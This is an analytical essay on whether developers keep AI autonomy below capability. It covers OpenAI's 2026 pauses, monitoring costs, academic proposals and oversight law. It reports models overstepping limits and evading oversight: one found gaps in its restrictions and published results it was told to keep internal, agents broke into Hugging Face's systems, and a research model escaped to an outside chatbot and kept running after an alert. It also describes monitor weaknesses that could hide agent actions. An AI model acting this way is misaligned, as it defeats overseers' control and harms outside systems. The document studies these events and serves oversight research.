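In cybersecurity, a model rated High can develop working attacks on well-defended systems or give meaningful help with a complex, stealthy intrusion (OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* gives the full definition). A model rated Critical can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened systems "without human intervention", or carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. The Critical threshold is therefore partly a test of how well a model works without help, so the same skill that makes a coding agent worth leaving alone overnight can push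 it over the threshold.

The framework doesn't specify how much autonomy a Critical model should have. OpenAI could meet the requirement by cutting the model off from the internet, or by letting it run freely under a monitor that the company trusts. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

### OpenAI's pauses

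In the first half of 2026, OpenAI allowed limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The company then paused that use, its first pause of the year, for reasons that had little to do with thresholds. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In one case it spent an hour finding a gap in its restrictions, then published results it had been told to share only inside the company.

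OpenAI paused access and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the work until the user decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed some earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access, and by 20 July it was already tuning the monitor to interrupt less often.

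That month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. It stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case which work could resume. On 7 August it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused all internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

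For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and the early results from Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products continued. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

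On 1 September Astra became the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical. OpenAI still planned to release it broadly, but at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with more defenders to follow (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)). For other users, Astra refuses such work more reliably than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%.

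The tighter controls on training environments didn't prevent another failure. On 20 September a research model reached an outside chatbot from a restricted training environment. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their internal use with tools. Later that month it shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

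### What came back in the autumn

The September pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October but did not tell the public until 23 October. During the pause, it used teams of agents to attack its own research environments so that it could fix any weaknesses before restarting. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited internet connection. OpenAI said the agents found no way out that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors.

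OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages instead. It plans to keep this rule until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company didn't describe those safeguards. OpenAI will not resume training the model that got out in September, according to the Israeli news site ynet.

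Outsiders have had little chance to check these fixes. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). In November METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations began assessments inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

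OpenAI gives a model much more access once it moves from training to internal use. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, staff can then connect the model to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, while OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring. The ban on live internet access therefore applies before the model has finished safety training, when OpenAI knows least about it.

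Public releases also resumed. On 5 November OpenAI gave a few vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws that it also rated Critical. It planned to extend access within weeks to everyone approved for that tier, and gave them all the previous cyber model that day (CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1.

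Anthropic, whose models had also taken unauthorised actions on outside systems, made similar changes. It said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In October it ended live internet access in its internal tests, two weeks before OpenAI announced its own ban, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

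### Who, what and how long

A restriction can limit who may use a model, what the model may do, or how long it runs unwatched. Only the last two directly reduce its autonomy or authority. If OpenAI gives GPT-6 Cyber to fifty companies instead of fifty thousand, fewer people can misuse it, but each company could still let it work all night without approving any of its actions.

| Step | What it mainly limited | Position by mid-November |
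|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model paused | All internal use, then how long it ran unwatched | Limited use restored in the summer, with monitoring of whole sessions |
| Astra's advanced cyber functions restricted | Who could use them | Access widening in stages |
| August training pause | Whether models could train at all | Training resumed under stricter security and monitoring |
| September pause | Training, evaluation and tool use | Ended after 11 days, but without live internet access in training |
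| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Who could use it | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 instead |
| Anthropic's internal tests | What models could reach | No live internet access |

The training pauses are weak evidence of how much autonomy customers granted. A programmer at the payments company could have left an older OpenAI model running on any night in August. The pauses did reduce autonomy inside the laboratory, because models in training also run code and use tools, often with nobody watching.

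A monitored agent still acts without waiting for approval, and a person makes a decision only if the monitor stops it. With Astra, users of ChatGPT or Codex may then get to choose whether the task continues, but a task that a company runs through the API stops without offering that choice.

### The price of monitoring

Monitoring lets a developer keep most of the benefit of autonomy. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. If an agent runs for a week and uses $2,000 of computing, the monitor adds about $400. Paying people $50 an hour to watch the agent for all 168 hours would cost $8,400. A developer that has to supervise a dangerous model has a strong reason to build a monitor instead of returning to human supervision.

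False alarms are more likely to interrupt longer tasks. If a monitor wrongly stops an agent once every 200 hours on average, a two-hour task has a 99% chance of finishing without an interruption, but a 100-hour task has only a 61% chance. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long agent tasks, and said it would adjust them to reduce these interruptions. That could mean making the monitor more accurate or making it more permissive.

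A monitor also has to be able to stop the agent. On 20 September the monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a member of staff picked it up three minutes later. The agent did not stop automatically as staff expected, and in the confusion it ran for about another two and a half hours, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). An agent that acted every ten seconds could have taken about 1,000 actions in that time.

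Under OpenAI's August rule, staff had 30 minutes to show that a top-priority alert was false, and were otherwise expected to pause the work. If the September alert was top priority, they missed that deadline by about two hours. OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Control Room would have saved little time in September if the main delay was in deciding to give the order.

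### Broken link or delay?

One reading of these events is that once a model is capable enough to do serious harm, its developer gives it less freedom, so autonomy no longer rises with capability. The other is that the developer only delays giving the model more autonomy until it has built a monitor it trusts.

Astra fits the first reading best. OpenAI called it its most aligned model to date. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI still applied stricter controls to Astra because of what the model could do if someone misused it or its alignment failed, not because it had behaved badly.

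But OpenAI mainly restricted Astra's work in one field. Customers could still give it long tasks in finance or science, subject to monitoring. Those customers could have reason to delegate more to a better model.

The long-horizon model fits the second reading almost exactly. OpenAI withdrew its autonomy because the model was persistent enough to get around restrictions, then restored some of it once the company could monitor whole sessions. Both training pauses also fit, though the September one left a lasting restriction. GPT-6.1 fits neither reading well. OpenAI shelved it because it didn't stay within its instructions as reliably as the company wanted, and an owner would withhold autonomy from an unreliable model even if it posed no special danger.

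I think delay explains more of these cases. The pauses lasted from 11 days to several weeks, while people have kept control of airliners or medical scans for years. However, all of these cases happened within one year, and the companies mostly judged their own safeguards. A more serious incident could make the next pause much longer.

Training without internet access is now the best test of whether danger stops developers from giving more capable models more autonomy or only delays them. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep the restriction through several generations of better models, danger will have stopped them, at least during training. If they reconnect their models once monitoring improves, the restriction will have only delayed the increase in autonomy.

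Competition will affect which of these happens. InfoCom reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had questioned whether the safety benefits of cutting AI data centres off from the internet would justify the burden for a company that did it alone. OpenAI has avoided part of that burden by keeping the connections it needs to run and supervise experiments. Anthropic moved first, so OpenAI isn't acting alone, but neither company has promised to wait for the other before reconnecting its models.

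## Can rules or design hold autonomy below capability?

Rules and design can hold autonomy below capability, and in some places they do, but keeping it there as systems improve is harder. Most permission schemes let the limit rise with performance, and the proposals that don't would require someone to give up useful work.

### The case that people can choose

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that people can choose how much power AI gets. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but argue that safety depends on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. They would limit the power that capable systems get. People who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, tend to think that very capable systems will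 gain power whatever anyone does, so they try instead to give those systems the right goals.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to help keep autonomy below capability. A new method has to become a product, and then people have to change their habits and organisations have to change their structure. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

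Such caution can be sensible. The health software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

Where caution isn't enough, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on liability and regulation. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies skimped on safety to compete until regulation made them pay for the harm. The essay's example of failure is social media, where social harms are hard to trace to a particular feed, so neither the market nor regulators did much about them. An agent that wrongly refuses refunds may be more like social media than steamboats, since many customers will never find out what went wrong.

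Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, monitoring, narrow access rights, automatic shut-offs and reversible actions to having people approve every action. They think requiring approval usually leads to rubber-stamping or to losing out to a less safe competitor. Their position concedes much of the claim that autonomy rises with capability, because an agent under these controls still acts without waiting for approval. They think people can still limit the agent's authority, and so the damage it can do.

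They also expect market forces to be the main thing keeping AI under control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. This is convincing for common errors but less so for rare disasters, because a firm can lose no more than it is worth, even if the damage is greater. The essay also leaves out military AI, where the pressure for speed is strongest.

### Do general agents spread faster?

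The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, but the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. A hospital needs long meetings, a contract and training sessions before it can use a sepsis predictor, while a doctor can open ChatGPT between patients. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. General models spread this way, often without the employer's permission, because they fit into existing work about as easily as a human assistant does.

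These figures measure use, so they don't show that autonomy spreads quickly. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to look for problems in a treatment plan still decides on the treatment. But a software company can spread autonomy quickly too, by changing a default setting. When Anthropic made automatic approval the default in Claude Code, agents gained autonomy on many users' computers without the users' employers having to reorganise anything.

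The AI Futures Project's argument is strongest for AI laboratories, which it expects to adopt new models first. They face little regulation and know how to use their own products. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures on their internal agents support this expectation. Slow adoption therefore gives much more protection in hospitals and courts than in the laboratories that build the next model.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the reply mostly failed to engage with their argument. They said many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious to everyone. They also described their view as a prescription as much as a prediction. If programmers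 keep loosening their controls, that is evidence against the prediction but not against the prescription.

Writing in *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt ran to thousands of lines, and Google hadn't released the code. They still accepted mounting evidence that agents can work almost alone on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods.

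That month they also stressed that slow adoption by organisations doesn't hold back attackers, since a criminal can give an agent full autonomy on the day it comes out. They propose strengthening defences across society, because they think restrictions on what companies may release have serious drawbacks and are hard to enforce when rivals can catch up within months.

### Machines that only answer

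*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes limiting autonomy through a system's design. Its "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own in the world and few means of affecting it. One part would produce theories that could explain the available data, and another would use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Because the system would weigh many theories instead of choosing one, it should express doubt when they disagree.

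Such a system could tell the payments company that a refund claim has a 70% chance of being fraudulent, but a clerk would have to act on that. The company might then need to keep the 18 clerks it would otherwise have moved, at a cost of up to $1.1 million a year. The developer would lose more if its customers bought agents from someone else. The design therefore suits public or charitable funding better than a company competing to sell agents, and Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to work on it.

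Scientist AI would still need a rule to protect its design. Like tool AI, the design is unstable, because anyone could write a short program that repeatedly asks the system which action would best achieve some goal and carries out each answer.

The paper also suggests using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for ordinary agents. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes serious harm and block the action if that chance was too high. This gives up far less value, but it leaves the agent with its autonomy, and a guardrail that worked well would be a good reason to stop asking people to approve actions. The limit would also have to account for how many actions the agent takes. If the guardrail allowed any action with less than a one in 10,000 chance of serious harm, an agent that took 2,000 actions a day, all just under the limit, would cause serious harm about every five days.

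### Stopping short of full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should not build systems with the highest level of autonomy. They rank systems by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and whether to continue, and at the highest, it writes and runs new code. They say the risk to people grows with each piece of control that users hand over.

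It is hard to decide which agents belong in the top level. Coding agents already write and run new code, usually within some limits. If the top level includes all of them, the proposal would take away a product programmers use every day, but if it includes only agents with no fixed limits, the proposal would not affect the payments company's overnight agent.

Suppose a rule did forbid the overnight run, which saves the company $300 a night on 250 nights a year. The ban would cost the company $75,000 a year. If the worst thing the agent could do overnight would cost $5 million, the ban is worth having when the yearly chance of that is above 1.5%. But if most of the $5 million would fall on customers, the company would be paying for a ban that mainly benefits them. The company will therefore oppose the ban, even though it may be good for everyone taken together, and customers are unlikely to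 know enough to argue for it.

### Permission as a separate decision

Companies can also set a system's permissions separately, without changing the technology. Zheng and colleagues, who work at ExxonMobil, rate each system twice, once for what it can do (C1 to C5) and once for what it may do (A1 to A5). A system at A2 only advises, one at A3 acts under supervision, and one at A4 pursues a goal without anyone approving the steps.

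The paper describes two systems in use. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It is capable enough for A4, but the company holds it at A3 because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could work at A3, but the company keeps it at A2 because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

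So a large company does hold its agents' autonomy below their capability. It is less clear that this breaks the link between the two. Capability sets the highest permission a system can get, so a better model can be given more. Of the two systems, the more capable one also has more autonomy. The company built the engineering assistant so that parts of its work could move up to A3 as automatic checks improve. The paper gives no figures on accidents or savings, and it was written by employees of the company whose scheme it describes.

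Two organisations with the same evidence could also reach different decisions because one starts from high autonomy and the other from low autonomy. Reviewers at ExxonMobil first establish the most autonomy a system could handle, then ask whether the risk is acceptable, going down as far as A1 if necessary. In aviation, by contrast, the burden of proof is on whoever wants to remove a pilot.

*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes that an organisation write down which actions an agent may take and when it must ask for help, and then show that its systems can enforce this. A monitoring tool would count only if someone had tested it for that use. An earlier approval would apply only while its conditions held, so a new model could need a new assessment. The paper's example is a fictional bank, and nobody yet knows whether the method leads to better decisions.

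### Autonomy that agents earn

Experts from AI companies, government institutes and universities who met in Singapore in May 2026 recommend that developers use an agent's record to decide when to relax approval requirements, instead of fixing its autonomy in advance. People would still make decisions at set points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is. This policy would turn the tendency to give more reliable agents more autonomy into a rule.

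Narayanan and Kapoor count on something similar to keep people safe. They imagine an owner sending a robot to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, the owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with an important decision.

Earning autonomy this way is sound for work like small refunds. Errors cost little and are frequent enough to measure, most are discovered within months, and next month's claims look much like this month's. The company can also withdraw the permission, provided it has kept enough clerks to do the work.

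A good record can mislead, though, even when nobody is cheating. Suppose the refund agent errs on 3% of claims, but its record includes only the errors that clerks catch. If they catch half, the record shows an error rate of 1.5%, still above the 1% at which review stops being worth its cost. If they catch only 13.6%, the share of planted commands that testers refused in Anthropic's study, the record shows 0.4%, and the agent is freed from review because the clerks weren't paying attention.

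An average also doesn't show what kind of errors an agent makes. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper, co-authored by Kapoor and Narayanan, that proposes developers measure reliability separately from accuracy. Two agents might each get 97% of claims right, but one always fails on the same 3% while the other fails at random on each try. Running the second agent three times on each claim and taking the majority answer would cut its errors to about 0.3%. Repeated runs wouldn't help the first agent, but the company could send the claims that agent gets wrong to a clerk if it knew which they were. Cuneo and colleagues similarly note that a good overall score can conceal a small set of unacceptable errors.

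In the worst case, an agent behaves well because people are watching, or because it is waiting for more power. Its good record would then not show that it can be trusted with that power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can tackle partly by examining the inside of the system, and they expect better AI to improve detection too. They may be right, but if developers have to look inside an agent to know whether its good behaviour will last, a clean record isn't enough to justify giving it access to anything that could cause a catastrophe.

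### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and must stay aware of the tendency to trust machines too much. The article doesn't generally require anyone to approve each decision. A system that acts first and lets a person reverse the result might comply, so the law limits autonomy less than people tend to think.

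It also has gaps. The high-risk list includes hiring and credit scoring but excludes financial fraud detection. The payments company's refund and coding agents would probably fall outside the list.

Companies originally had to comply from August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the type of system. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The longer delay is sixteen months. In that time a company could switch models several times and close a department, so the people who are supposed to oversee the system under the law may have left before the rules apply.

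California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone covers a kind of decision that is well suited to human review. If a manager's time costs $50 an hour, an employer that dismisses 200 people a year could spend two hours on each case for about $20,000. The worker bears most of the loss from a mistake, so without a law the employer has too little reason to pay for the check. But the ban's effect depends on what "alone" means in practice. If a manager takes part only by signing a list of fifty names in ten minutes, the AI still makes the decision almost entirely by itself.

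### Can required oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies assign them. He argued that requiring it anyway makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor blame the person overseeing it.

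Suppose a benefits agency wants to use software that wrongly rejects 1,000 claims a year. The public might never accept the software without human review, so the agency promises that an official will check every rejection, and then adopts it. If the officials catch 13.6% of the errors, 864 claims a year are still wrongly rejected by a system that the promise of review made politically possible.

This is a strong objection to any law that requires only a person's presence, and research on inattentive reviewers has strengthened it since Green wrote. But abolishing the duty wouldn't stop agencies from using the software, and some would use it with nobody checking. Even a poor reviewer gives a rejected claimant someone to appeal to. People can also oversee some decisions well if they have enough time and information, and few enough cases, as with dismissals.

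Green's remedy goes further than that reply. Before an agency could use an algorithm, he would make it justify using one at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then get public approval. If the benefits agency's officials missed most of the wrong rejections in a test, it would have to improve the review or do without the software. Agencies would spend time and money on this, and claimants would wait longer for any real improvement the software could bring. As in aviation, the organisation that wants the machine to decide would bear the burden of proof.
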